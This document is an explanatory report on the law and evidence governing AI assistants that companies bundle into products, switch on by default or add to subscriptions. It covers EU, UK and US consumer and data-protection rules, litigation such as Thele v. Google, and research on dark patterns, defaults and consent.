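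The Düsseldorf judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Other EU countries may be more lenient, because the 1993 directive makes an exception for open-ended contracts if the company gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. But Austria is also strict, and its Supreme Court found DAZN's clauses on price increases and contract changes unlawful, according to VOL.AT's *OGH*.

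Few people would sue over €24. In one German case, a customer who challenged price increases going back to 2019 recovered €191.60. Collective claims are more practical, and Basic Tutorials' *Amazon Prime price increase 2022* reports that Prime members can now join one to seek refunds.

### The British version

The UK did not implement the Digital Content Directive, so British consumers have no direct equivalent of Article 19 or its 30-day right to leave. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader that has reserved the right to modify digital content may add features as long as the content still matches its description and the information the trader gave before the sale. A company that added a free assistant in June could therefore defend the change fairly easily.

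The clause itself must still be fair. The Act's list of suspect terms, which closely follows the EU's, includes terms that let a trader change a product without a valid reason or raise the price without letting the consumer cancel. As in the 1993 directive, a trader has more freedom to change the terms of an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer can leave.

A surcharge in June would therefore be risky in Britain if Clara could not cancel and get back the rest of her prepaid fee. The increase at renewal is easier to justify, as long as the seller tells her about it clearly and in good time. The CMA is examining whether Microsoft's renewal notices did this. Once the planned cooling-off period for yearly renewals takes effect, she could also cancel soon after renewing.

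### Notice and continued use in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 19 either. State contract law governs most changes. Companies commonly include clauses that let them amend their terms at any time and that treat continued use of the service as acceptance. Courts often enforce such clauses if the company gave clear notice and the customer could leave.

Continued use of a service is weak evidence that a customer accepted new terms if the company never told them about the change. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a phone company posted new terms on its website, including extra charges and a requirement to settle disputes by arbitration. One customer kept using the service for four years without knowing about them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the new terms did not bind him because customers have no duty to keep checking a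 website for changes.

Even notice may not be enough. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the bank sent customers new arbitration terms with their bills, relying on a clause that let it change its terms. A California appeals court held that the clause did not let the bank add an entirely new kind of term that customers could not have expected when they opened their accounts. Clara's seller could reply that an optional assistant takes no rights away from her. It would have more trouble defending new terms that let it train AI on notes she had already written.

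The FTC warned in its February 2024 blog post *AI (and other) Companies* that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the main passage, which concerns companies that start sharing people's data or using it to train AI and disclose this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), the company needs consent, and a quiet update is not a substitute.

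The post is guidance and binds nobody, including the FTC, whose leadership has since changed. But its legal theory still stands, because Section 5 of the FTC Act is the same and the theory is older than the post. One of the post's examples is a 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which had changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data. It is uncertain how eagerly the present FTC would use the theory against an AI company.

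The warning is also limited to new uses of data, so it would not help Clara if she objected only to the price or to having an assistant at all. If the seller had promised to keep her notes to itself and now sends them to an outside AI company, the case is close to Gateway. The warning hardly applies if the assistant runs on her own device and sends nothing out.

In the United States too, it matters whether a company raises the price during a subscription term or at renewal. A company that has taken payment for a year has little basis for charging more before the year ends, and a court might refuse to enforce a clause that let the company change its own obligations at will. At renewal, it can generally set a new price if it gives notice and meets the legal duties that apply before a recurring charge.

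### If the customer is a business

Now suppose Clara runs a five-person accounting firm and bought the service for her staff. The notes contain details of clients' finances, so an assistant that reads them could cause her more trouble than it would cause most consumers, but she has much less protection than they do.

The Digital Content Directive covers only contracts between traders and consumers, so her firm has no right under Article 19 to a valid reason, an unchanged price or free cancellation. Bauermeister notes that Germany's specific ban on unreasonable change clauses does not protect businesses either, and the order against DAZN expressly excluded business customers. German courts can still use a more general test to strike down a standard term that is unfair to a business, but they must take commercial custom into account.

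In Britain, when a business buys on a seller's standard terms, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops the seller from relying on an unreasonable clause to supply something substantially different from what the business reasonably expected. Adding an assistant to a note-taking service may not make it substantially different. Australia gives small firms more protection, with a ban on unfair standard terms that covers businesses with fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million. The law lists a one-sided power to change a contract as an example of a term that may be unfair.

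American contract law applies to both groups, and the FTC has sometimes used Section 5 to protect small businesses. But courts tend to expect a company to read what it signs.

Elsewhere, a business's protection depends mostly on what it negotiated. A large employer can insist on a fixed price for three years, or a setting that lets its administrators turn off every AI feature. A five-person firm usually has to accept the standard terms. Microsoft was due to raise its business prices in July 2026, and heise online's *Microsoft significantly increases prices for Microsoft 365 from July 2026* reports that the company justified the increase partly by new AI features. A small firm that did not want those features could look for another supplier, but it could not object under Article 19.

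## What if the assistant is free and simply switched on?

Consumer law can apply to a free assistant, but the claims are weaker than those about paid upgrades because the user has usually bought nothing and lost no money. A regulator has to find a decision other than a purchase that the company distorted, or a harm other than lost money. Data protection law is often more useful because it applies whether or not anyone pays, but it governs what the assistant does with personal data, not whether the user must have the assistant.

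### How free assistants arrive

Meta AI appears in WhatsApp as a blue circle on the main chat screen, where many European users first saw it in spring 2025. They could ignore it but not remove it. According to the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*, WhatsApp called the assistant "entirely optional" and compared it to other permanent features such as Channels and Status. WhatsApp also said the assistant could read only what people shared with it, because personal messages remain encrypted. Medina (2026) explains in *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp* that there was still no option to remove it in late November 2026, although users can delete their chats with it. *Meta AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, adds that WhatsApp's search bar now runs on the assistant, which makes it harder to ignore.

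Microsoft installs its Copilot app automatically on Windows computers that have the business versions of its office software. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) said this "does not require user interaction" and would help people discover Copilot's features. Microsoft paused the installations because of a technical fault and was due to resume them in mid-June 2026 and finish by mid-July. Administrators can opt out, and Microsoft says the app does not reinstall itself if a user removes it.

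Customers in the European Economic Area are exempt, even for computers they use elsewhere, so a French company's laptop in the United States does not get the app. An American company's laptop in France does. Microsoft's notice gives no reason, but TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will be automatically installed on 365 Clients in October* attributes the exemption to recent EU rulings. If that is right, competition law is a more likely explanation than consumer law, which gives business customers little protection.

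In December 2025, owners of some LG televisions found a Copilot tile on their screens after a software update. *LG quietly added an unremovable Microsoft Copilot app to TVs* (Engadget, 2025) reports that Engadget staff had the tile on sets from 2022 and 2023 and could hide it but not delete it. LG responded that the tile only opened Copilot's website in the television's browser and that the microphone stayed off unless the user allowed it, according to *LG responds swiftly to user backlash* (Tom's Hardware). LG promised to make the tile removable but did not say when.

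Google's Chrome browser downloads an AI model called Gemini Nano without asking first. The model takes up about 4 GB and powers features such as a writing aid. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes how a reporter deleted the file from a Mac in May 2026 and saw it return within minutes. Google replied that the model also detects scams, works without sending data to the cloud and uninstalls itself when a computer is short of resources. In February 2026, Google had started offering a switch to remove the model.

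Mozilla gave Firefox users a much simpler way to refuse. Since February 2026 the browser has had a single switch, "Block AI enhancements", that turns off its generative AI features, including future ones, and stops pop-ups promoting them. The setting stays in place after updates. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* says many users told the company they wanted nothing to do with AI, while others wanted useful AI tools. Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch* notes that users can also block everything and then turn individual features back on. Users still have to find the switch, and AI features may be easier to separate from a browser than from a search engine. But Mozilla's example makes it hard for a company with a similar product to claim that a general off switch is impractical.

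### The lawsuits over Gemini

In November 2025, Gmail user Thomas Thele sued Google in the United States over a default setting. He alleged that Google had turned on "Smart features" in Gmail, Chat and Meet without telling him, which let its Gemini assistant track his private communications. According to the complaint, Google had previously asked users to opt in. The National Law Review reported that Thele proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose communications Gemini had tracked this way. Google denied wrongdoing and said publicly that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use the content of Gmail messages to train Gemini.

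Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case, *Thele v. Google*, on 7 July 2026. People who sue in federal court must show a concrete injury, but Thele and his fellow plaintiff had described only what Gemini could do with their data and had not identified any message it had used. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that the judge noted the plaintiffs had seen no sign of Gemini using their data, such as adverts or suggestions tailored to them.

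The judge also held that the plaintiffs could not seek an injunction, because they could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends companies in such cases, thinks the ruling on injury could affect many other AI privacy claims. The ruling on injunctions could matter just as much for defaults, because anyone who sues over a default has already discovered it and can usually turn it off. On this reasoning, almost nobody could get a court order to protect people who have not noticed the default.

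The court did not decide whether Google had obtained consent or whether the default was lawful. It let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. The amended complaint accuses Google of secretly scanning their messages and video chats while presenting the feature as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December 2026.

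Users have a stronger case if they can point to data that a company collected. In June 2026 another federal judge in California let Chrome users pursue wiretap and privacy claims over the browser's data collection. Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) explains that Google had not shown, at that early stage, that the users had consented. But consent can also prevent users from suing together, and few people will go to court alone over a free feature. A year earlier, a judge refused to let Chrome users bring a class action over data collection because they differed in what they had understood and agreed to, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome Data Privacy Suit Can't Proceed as Class Action* (2025) reported.

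A class action may be easier if users complain that the company failed to inform them. In July 2025 a federal judge let tens of millions of users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, sue together over the recording and storage of their conversations. The OECD's *Amazon Faces Class Action Lawsuit Over Alexa's Deceptive Voice Recording Practices* (2025) says their claims rely partly on consumer protection law. The allegations remain unproven.

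A new case about schools may test what happens when users cannot change the settings themselves. On 1 December 2026 eight parents sued Google in Texas to have Gemini removed from its products for schoolchildren or, failing that, turned off by default unless a parent consents. They seek no money, according to Stanciuc's *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (2026). Their lawyers allege mostly psychological, educational and privacy harms in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026).

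Google says it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. In November it announced that student accounts would start with Gemini switched off. However, a school cannot keep Google Search without its AI features, such as generated summaries. Google could still argue that the parents have not shown a concrete injury. Google would find it harder to argue that a pupil can remove the risk by changing a setting that the school or Google controls.

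### Is leaving a default in place a decision?

For practices not on the blacklist, a regulator in the EU or the UK must usually identify a transactional decision. Letting a subscription renew counts as one, but it is less clear whether leaving a free assistant switched on does.

The EU's Court of Justice reads "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a supermarket's advert for a laptop, it held that deciding to enter a shop can count as one. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive extends the term to free online services, where it covers clicking on a link or continuing to use the service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that view, a person who opens an assistant because its button looks like the ordinary search button has made a transactional decision. However, national courts do not have to follow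 the guidance, and the Court of Justice appears not to have ruled on an assistant that is on by default.

Even if leaving a setting alone counts as a decision, the regulator must show that people would probably have decided differently without the unfair practice. Suppose an email program starts summarising every message, and the company puts the off switch four menus deep without mentioning it. Many people who would have turned the summaries off will leave them on. A regulator could argue that the company misled them about their options, and could support the claim with surveys or tests of a more visible switch.

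If users can't turn the assistant off, their only decision is whether to keep the program. The regulator would have to show that some users would have left if the company had behaved properly, but few people would stop using a messaging app their family uses just because it has an unwanted button. An assistant that nobody can remove is therefore harder to challenge than one with a hidden off switch, even though it gives users less choice.

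WhatsApp's description of Meta AI as "entirely optional" has a similar weakness as the basis for a claim. Some people could take the phrase to mean that they can remove the assistant, when they can only choose not to use it. They soon discover this, though, and most will keep WhatsApp anyway. The blacklist does not require proof of a changed decision. Its ban on inertia selling can cover SIM cards with preactivated services, but it applies only if the trader demands payment or asks the customer to return or store the product.

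### Do personal data count as payment?

A regulator can partly avoid these problems by showing that users give the company valuable data in exchange for the service. The Italian Competition Authority did this in 2018, when it fined Facebook €10 million for two practices. Facebook had told people that signing up was free and always would be, without making clear enough that it would make money from their data. It had also preselected a setting for sharing data with other websites and apps.

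The Italian courts upheld the finding on the "free" claim. In 2021 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that consumer law applied even though users paid no money. Facebook argued that personal data are not goods that people can trade, and that only data protection law should apply. The court answered that Facebook was using the data commercially, so people needed to know this before deciding whether to join.

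The same reasoning could apply to an assistant that a company describes as free. Meta announced that from December 2025 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise adverts, although not initially in the EU or the UK. A company that did this in Europe and told users only that the assistant was free would risk a similar finding. But the theory mainly requires disclosure, so a clear sentence about advertising next to the word "free" might satisfy it, and the assistant could stay. The theory would also be of little use against LG's tile, which only opened a website, or an AI model that keeps the user's data on the computer.

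The courts rejected the Authority's claim that the preselected setting was an aggressive practice. They found that the setting did not by itself send any data to other companies, because users still had to take further steps to connect an app. A default that only makes something available is therefore unlikely to be an aggressive practice. An assistant that starts reading messages as soon as the company switches it on is easier to criticise, because the user takes no further step.

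The EU's Digital Content Directive, which limits changes to digital services, also applies when consumers provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or comply with the law. A company that earns advertising revenue from a free app may therefore have to follow the directive's rules on changes when it adds an assistant. But the directive's right to end the contract adds little for someone who could already delete the app at any time.

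### Time, attention, storage and privacy as injury

American law does not require a transactional decision, but an unfair practice must cause substantial injury. Unlike Thele, the FTC can sue without showing that it was harmed itself, and it can also act on likely harm to the public.

Lost time can count as harm, at least when it accompanies a more serious problem. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), fraudsters had used a website to create cheques drawn on other people's bank accounts. The Ninth Circuit counted the time and trouble victims spent getting their money back, even if the bank eventually repaid them. The harm from a default assistant is much smaller for each person. If 100 million people each spend 30 seconds finding the off switch, they lose about 830,000 hours in total. The FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but a court may regard half a minute as trivial.

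The claim is stronger if the company makes its software hard to remove. In 2006 Zango, which distributed software that showed pop-up adverts, agreed to pay $3 million to settle FTC allegations that it had installed the software without consent and deliberately made it hard to find and delete. A company that kept reinstalling an assistant after users had removed it would resemble Zango, although an assistant may be useful and Zango's software existed to interrupt people with adverts. A case based only on the attention an assistant takes up would be weak, because annoyance ordinarily does not count as substantial injury.

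Storage is easier to measure. Chrome's 4 GB model takes up less than 2% of a 256 GB drive, which most users would never notice, but the download could cost them money on a metered connection. Google has reduced the problem by saying on its help page that the model needs 20 GB of free disk space, as Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation*.

Users must also have no reasonable way to avoid the injury. Google can point to the switch in Chrome's settings, but Alexander Hanff, the computer scientist who publicised the downloads, appears to have missed it, which is some evidence that ordinary users could not be expected to find it. Hanff argues on his website, That Privacy Guy, that the download exposes Google to liability under Section 5 of the FTC Act and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. This is one critic's view, and the benefits of scam detection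 would count in Google's favour under the American test.

The FTC has treated loss of privacy as substantial injury. In 2017 the television maker Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle claims by the FTC and New Jersey that it had recorded what people watched on 11 million sets, second by second, through a feature that was on by default. Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chair, supported the settlement but said the agency needed to examine more rigorously what counts as substantial injury in cases about information. The theory used against Vizio could cover an assistant that records conversations in the living room, but not LG's tile if, as LG says, the microphone needs permission.

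### When repeated prompts become undue influence

Some companies let people refuse an assistant but keep asking them to use it. Amazon has automatically moved Prime members to Alexa+, a newer version of its voice assistant, at no extra charge. Members can return to the old version by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus", according to Android Authority. Some who did so reported repeated messages urging them to go back to Alexa+, according to Storyboard18.

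Neither EU nor UK law sets a fixed limit on how many times a company can prompt a user. Undue influence depends on pressure, and courts consider its timing and persistence. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice held that requiring a phone company's customers to sign a contract while the courier waited was not aggressive in itself. It could become so if the courier made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking, for example by warning that they would get a worse deal if they delayed.

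By that standard, a monthly reminder that the user can close with one click is probably lawful, even if it is irritating. A prompt that returns after every refusal and blocks the screen while the user is working is closer to undue influence, especially if it falsely warns that documents may stop opening. The company's power over the user also matters, and it is greater for a program that holds ten years of someone's files than for a voice assistant that mainly sets timers. If the assistant is free, the regulator must still connect the pressure to a transactional decision, such as whether to start using it or give it more data.

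The blacklist bans persistent and unwanted solicitations without requiring proof of pressure. It is unclear whether the EU version covers pop-ups inside a program, though the EU's proposed ban on nagging may settle this. If a user refuses to let a very large platform combine their personal data across services, the Digital Markets Act already bars the platform from asking again for the same purpose within a year. That rule does not stop the platform from promoting its assistant every day.

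### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even when there is no purchase, transactional decision or injury. A company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and for an assistant this is usually consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest".

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must give it through a clear action. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not enough. Leaving an assistant switched on is therefore not consent to its use of data. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that users of a dominant platform must be able to refuse data uses that the service does not need and still use the service. The company may have to offer an equivalent version without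 those uses, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

A company can use data without consent where this is necessary to perform its contract with the user. Someone who presses "Summarise" has asked the assistant to read that message. An email service would find it much harder to show that summarising every message is necessary, since email worked for decades without summaries.

Companies often prefer to rely on legitimate interest because they do not have to ask users first. The GDPR allows this because some useful processing, such as fraud detection, would be unworkable if everyone had to agree. The company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the user's interests must not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that offering users a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest.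 The company must still meet the other conditions, which depend partly on what users would reasonably expect. An assistant that reads private correspondence is harder to justify than one that reads only questions addressed to it. Legitimate interest is also not enough for processing health data and other sensitive information, which many inboxes contain.

When a company relies on legitimate interest, people can object. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could opt out. That protection may shrink. Rijo (2026) reported in *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018* that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, was drafting a legitimate-interest basis for AI training with no right to object.

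A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, covers storage on a user's device, even if the stored file contains no personal data. A company needs the user's consent unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. This rule is probably a better argument against Chrome's download than anything in consumer law. Google could reply that scam detection is part of the browser people asked for, but it would struggle to say the same of a writing aid.

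Agreeing to the use of data is still different from agreeing to have an assistant. Webwise, an Irish online safety site, tells readers how to object to Meta's use of their public Facebook and Instagram data for AI training, but also that they cannot hide or disable Meta AI in WhatsApp. Even if their objection succeeds, they still have the assistant. Other people may enjoy using an assistant but not want the company to train AI on their conversations.

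Choosing whether to share data comes closest to choosing whether to have an assistant when the assistant cannot work without that data. Google leaves Gmail's smart features off by default in the European Economic Area and the UK, so users there must turn them on to get the features that depend on them. Data protection law can do much less about an assistant that opens only when people click a button and reads only what they type into it.

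## How well does consent protect people in practice?

Consent protects people fairly well when a company asks a plain question while the user is paying attention, but badly when the supposed agreement is a long document, a setting that was already on, or a renewal that nobody noticed. Companies often introduce AI assistants in these last three ways.

Most of the evidence comes from older products, such as identity-theft protection, cookie banners and monthly subscriptions. Some of it applies to AI assistants almost unchanged, and some applies only by analogy.

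### How far a screen can change the answer

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on dark patterns. Luguri and Strahilevitz offered a representative sample of Americans an identity-theft protection plan of doubtful value and led them to believe the offer was real. The neutral version had two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". The mild version replaced them with "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and to decline, people had to choose the second and then say they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people could not skip for several seconds and a confusingly worded final question.

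About 11% of people accepted the plan on the neutral screen, 26% on the screen with mild dark patterns and 42% on the one with aggressive dark patterns. If everyone who accepted the neutral offer would also have accepted the others, the dark patterns account for more than half of the acceptances on the mild screen and nearly three-quarters on the aggressive one. On the screens with dark patterns, raising the price made no real difference to how many people accepted, and a second experiment confirmed this.

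The second experiment tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best, while "must act now" messages had no effect. Only aggressive designs made people angry, so a company that cares about its reputation has reason to choose mild ones. Less educated people were especially susceptible to the mild designs.

These results apply fairly directly to a paid AI upgrade that a company offers through similar screens. The percentages would differ, because many people want an AI assistant and few wanted the plan studied. More people would accept the AI upgrade on a neutral screen, so the design would probably explain a smaller share of acceptances.

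Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) tested cookie banners on real websites, using a browser extension that randomly changed their design. Hiding the other options behind one more click raised acceptance the most, while changes to colour and layout had smaller effects. A cookie banner is more like a request to let an assistant use personal data than like a purchase. But if the same pattern holds for assistants, a regulator should worry less about a colourful "Try AI" button than about an off switch several menus deep.

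Such designs are easy to find in products with AI. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collected 90 examples from 53 programs and apps over four months. Acrobat Reader promoted the same assistant in two toolbars, a menu, a pop-up and a prompt that appeared when the user selected text. Snapchat kept its assistant above all other conversations, even for people who never used it. On the social network X, users had to take five steps to stop the company from training AI on their data. The examples came from programs that the researchers and their contacts happened to use, so they cannot show how common these designs are. The researchers also did not measure how many people the designs persuaded.

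Warning people about manipulation may not be enough to protect them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users who recognised a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

### Agreement that nobody reads

Companies often rely on written terms to show that customers agreed to a change. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

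The researchers were testing the "informed minority" argument, a common defence of standard contracts. A seller usually cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones, so in a competitive market it should offer everyone decent terms to avoid losing the careful ones. This can work if, say, one buyer in ten reads the contract, but if only one or two in a thousand do, a seller loses almost nothing by ignoring them.

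This finding applies well to AI assistants because the products studied were software and AI terms are no easier to read. An assistant can now summarise a licence in seconds, but the user still has to think to ask. The finding does not show that people ignore the price, which usually appears on the main sales page. But if a clause lets a company add AI features later, hardly anyone will have seen it before the features arrive.

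Unread terms can also discourage people from complaining. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* reports how people responded to cases in which a seller lied about a product and the written contract contradicted the lie. People without legal training tended to think the customer had consented and would be bound by the contract. The fine print also made them less inclined to complain, sue or warn others. This matters for enforcement because regulators rely partly on complaints, as the ACCC did in the Microsoft case.

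### Defaults and forgotten subscriptions

A default affects people who never make a choice. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. In a choice between two options, that is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who end up with one of them from 37% to 63%. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. An assistant switched on by a familiar software company could easily look like both.

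However, *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) points out that the effects behind this average varied enormously, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. Researchers also disagree about the effect of nudges, the wider group of techniques that steer people without removing options. One review found a small to medium average effect, but Data Colada, a blog about research methods, notes that critics put it as low as zero after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. Both Data Colada and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) express doubt that a single average can describe such different interventions.

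This research is therefore a poor basis for predicting what share of users will leave an assistant on. The company could find out by switching the assistant on for a random half of its users and asking the other half whether they want it.

The evidence on subscriptions is better. Subscribers who get a new payment card usually have to enter its details to keep the service. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used this interruption to study about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services. For all ten, many more people left in the month their card changed.

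There are two possible explanations. People may have forgotten the subscription, or they may have known about it but found cancelling too much trouble. (When a card changes, staying becomes the option that takes effort.) The economists built a model of each:

| | Forgetting | Effort of cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra revenue from inertia | 87% | 120% |
| Range across the ten services | 14% to over 200% | 17% to 259% |
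| Reduction in the extra revenue if customers had to choose every six months | 45% | 48% |

In the first model, subscribers have an average 18% chance of considering their subscription in a given month, so they consider it about once every five or six months. Someone who no longer wants a $20-a-month AI subscription could easily pay another $100 before noticing that they still have it.

These estimates take the original subscribers as given, but some people who expect to forget to cancel may never sign up, which would reduce the gain to sellers. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people subscribed when the subscription would renew automatically, so people evidently anticipate some of their own inertia. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, Strulov-Shlain concludes that sellers earn much of their revenue from people who would rather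 not be their customers, but that it is unclear how bad this is without knowing why they stay.

The right remedy also depends on why people stay subscribed. A simple cancellation button helps people who struggle to cancel, but not people who have forgotten they are paying. Einav and colleagues think forgetting is probably more important, though they describe their evidence as circumstantial. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. If they are right, the FTC's click-to-cancel rule would have left much of the problem in place even if the Eighth Circuit had not vacated it. Reminders might help more, and requiring companies to ask customers periodically whether they want to continue probably would.

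The study applies very well to a separate AI subscription with monthly billing. It is less useful for an assistant inside an office suite, because a person may still want the suite and resent only the extra charge. The economists also excluded services without monthly billing, and many office customers pay yearly. Still, a few of the ten services raised their prices by $1 or $2 a month, with a negligible effect on cancellations. Customers may have thought the service was still worth the money, or they may not have noticed.

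### Do people notice or want bundled AI?

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when a built-in AI feature is removed. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on Chrome and gave them an extension that could alter their search pages. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often puts above its search results. A control group saw Google as usual.

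After two weeks, more than 95% of people in each of these groups said they had noticed no change or were unsure. The groups were equally satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily. Yet the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked 0.38 times on average if they saw it and 0.61 times if the extension had removed it.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on a free assistant that is on by default. It weakens the idea that continued use amounts to consent, because people can hardly be endorsing a feature if they do not notice its absence. But it also weakens the claim that the feature harms them, since those who kept it were no less satisfied. A short survey may miss small benefits and annoyances, and people might notice an assistant in their private email much sooner than a summary on a search page.

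People did notice a bigger change. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, every time they searched. Many more of them dropped out, and some installed other extensions to avoid the redirect. Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the experiment as exploratory because of the dropouts. The results suggest that users resist a conspicuous assistant when they can find a way out, but do little to resist a less obtrusive one.

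Surveys show that demand for AI is divided. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, found that 60% read AI summaries in search results. Three in ten said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. But about half of adults never use chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason and 54% gave concern about their personal information. An earlier survey by Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

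EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports a survey in which 71% of American adults said they would not pay extra for an AI assistant, and 31% said they would abandon a product if they could not turn its assistant off. The research on inertia suggests that far fewer would leave than say they would. Leaving can mean moving their files or persuading their relatives to change messaging apps.

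There appear to be no public figures on how many people switch off a bundled assistant. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, because people might like the assistant, ignore it or be unable to find the switch. They might also leave it on because switching it off would remove other features they want. Consumer Reports explains that turning off Gmail's smart features altogether also disables its spelling and grammar checks, so some people may keep the smart features on just for those checks.

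Data controls are often incomplete too. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an audit of 30 AI products. Users could opt out of model training on their data in 18 of the 29 products where that option applied, but could opt out of human review in only 6 of the 30. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) includes complaints from users. One person discovered after two years that a company had been training AI on their posts. Another had to supply screenshots proving that an AI model held their personal information before they could opt out. These are anecdotes, but they show that a company can technically offer a choice that is of little use.

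### The case against relying on consent

Legal scholars were criticising consent long before companies started bundling AI assistants. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), distinguish three ways it goes wrong. Consent is unwitting when people do not understand the agreement, the technology or the consequences. It is coerced when they would lose too much by refusing, and incapacitated when they cannot legally consent, as with young children.

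All three can occur with AI assistants. A person who leaves an email assistant on without knowing that it reads every message gives unwitting consent at best. A freelancer who accepts an assistant to avoid losing access to a program that all their clients use is closer to giving coerced consent, though in a much broader sense than consumer law gives the term. A pupil whose school uses Google's software may be too young to consent to Gemini, however clear the consent screen is.

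Richards and Hartzog argue that consent can work, and that it works best when requests are infrequent, the possible harm is easy to imagine and people have good reason to take each request seriously. Agreeing to surgery usually meets these conditions, but accepting new terms for a note-taking app does not.

Daniel Solove argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even a careful, well-informed person cannot manage their privacy one decision at a time, because too many organisations hold their data. The harm may also come later, when someone combines pieces of information that seemed harmless separately. A user might let an assistant read a restaurant booking, a pharmacy receipt and a calendar entry without foreseeing what the three together reveal about their health. But Solove also warns that if lawmakers respond by forbidding uses of data that some people would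 accept, they take away the choice that consent was supposed to protect.

Informed consent depends on disclosure, but Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that requiring businesses to disclose information rarely improves people's decisions. They argue that lawmakers keep requiring it because it seems cheap and respects people's freedom. Each disclosure contains too much information, and people receive too many disclosures. Simpler notices help only with the first problem, and most people do not want to study every decision anyway.

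This is a serious objection to remedies that only require a company to tell customers more. But it seems overstated for the Copilot emails. Microsoft could have added one sentence saying customers could keep their existing applications at the old price. A reader could understand and act on that sentence without learning anything about AI or contract law. The objection is much stronger when a company must explain how an assistant stores, shares and learns from ten years of notes.

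### The case for keeping it

The strongest reason to keep consent is that people want different things. One person saves an hour a week with a writing assistant, while another finds it distracting or objects to AI on principle. A regulator would harm the first person by banning the assistant and the second by letting the company impose it. Consent lets each of them choose, so nobody has to decide which of them is right.

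If every assistant had to start switched off, some people who would benefit from one would never turn it on, for the same reasons that others never turn it off. Whoever picks the default decides for many people, so the company should at least have to justify its choice, although the effect of defaults does not prove that "off" is the better one.

There is also evidence that well-designed choices protect people. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, nearly nine in ten people who saw the neutral screen turned down a dubious plan when all they had was a "Decline" button that worked as labeled. Einav and colleagues also found that more people stopped paying when a renewal required them to act. Some of them may have lost a service they wanted because they did not bother to enter a new card number. A company could reduce this problem by letting customers renew with one click.

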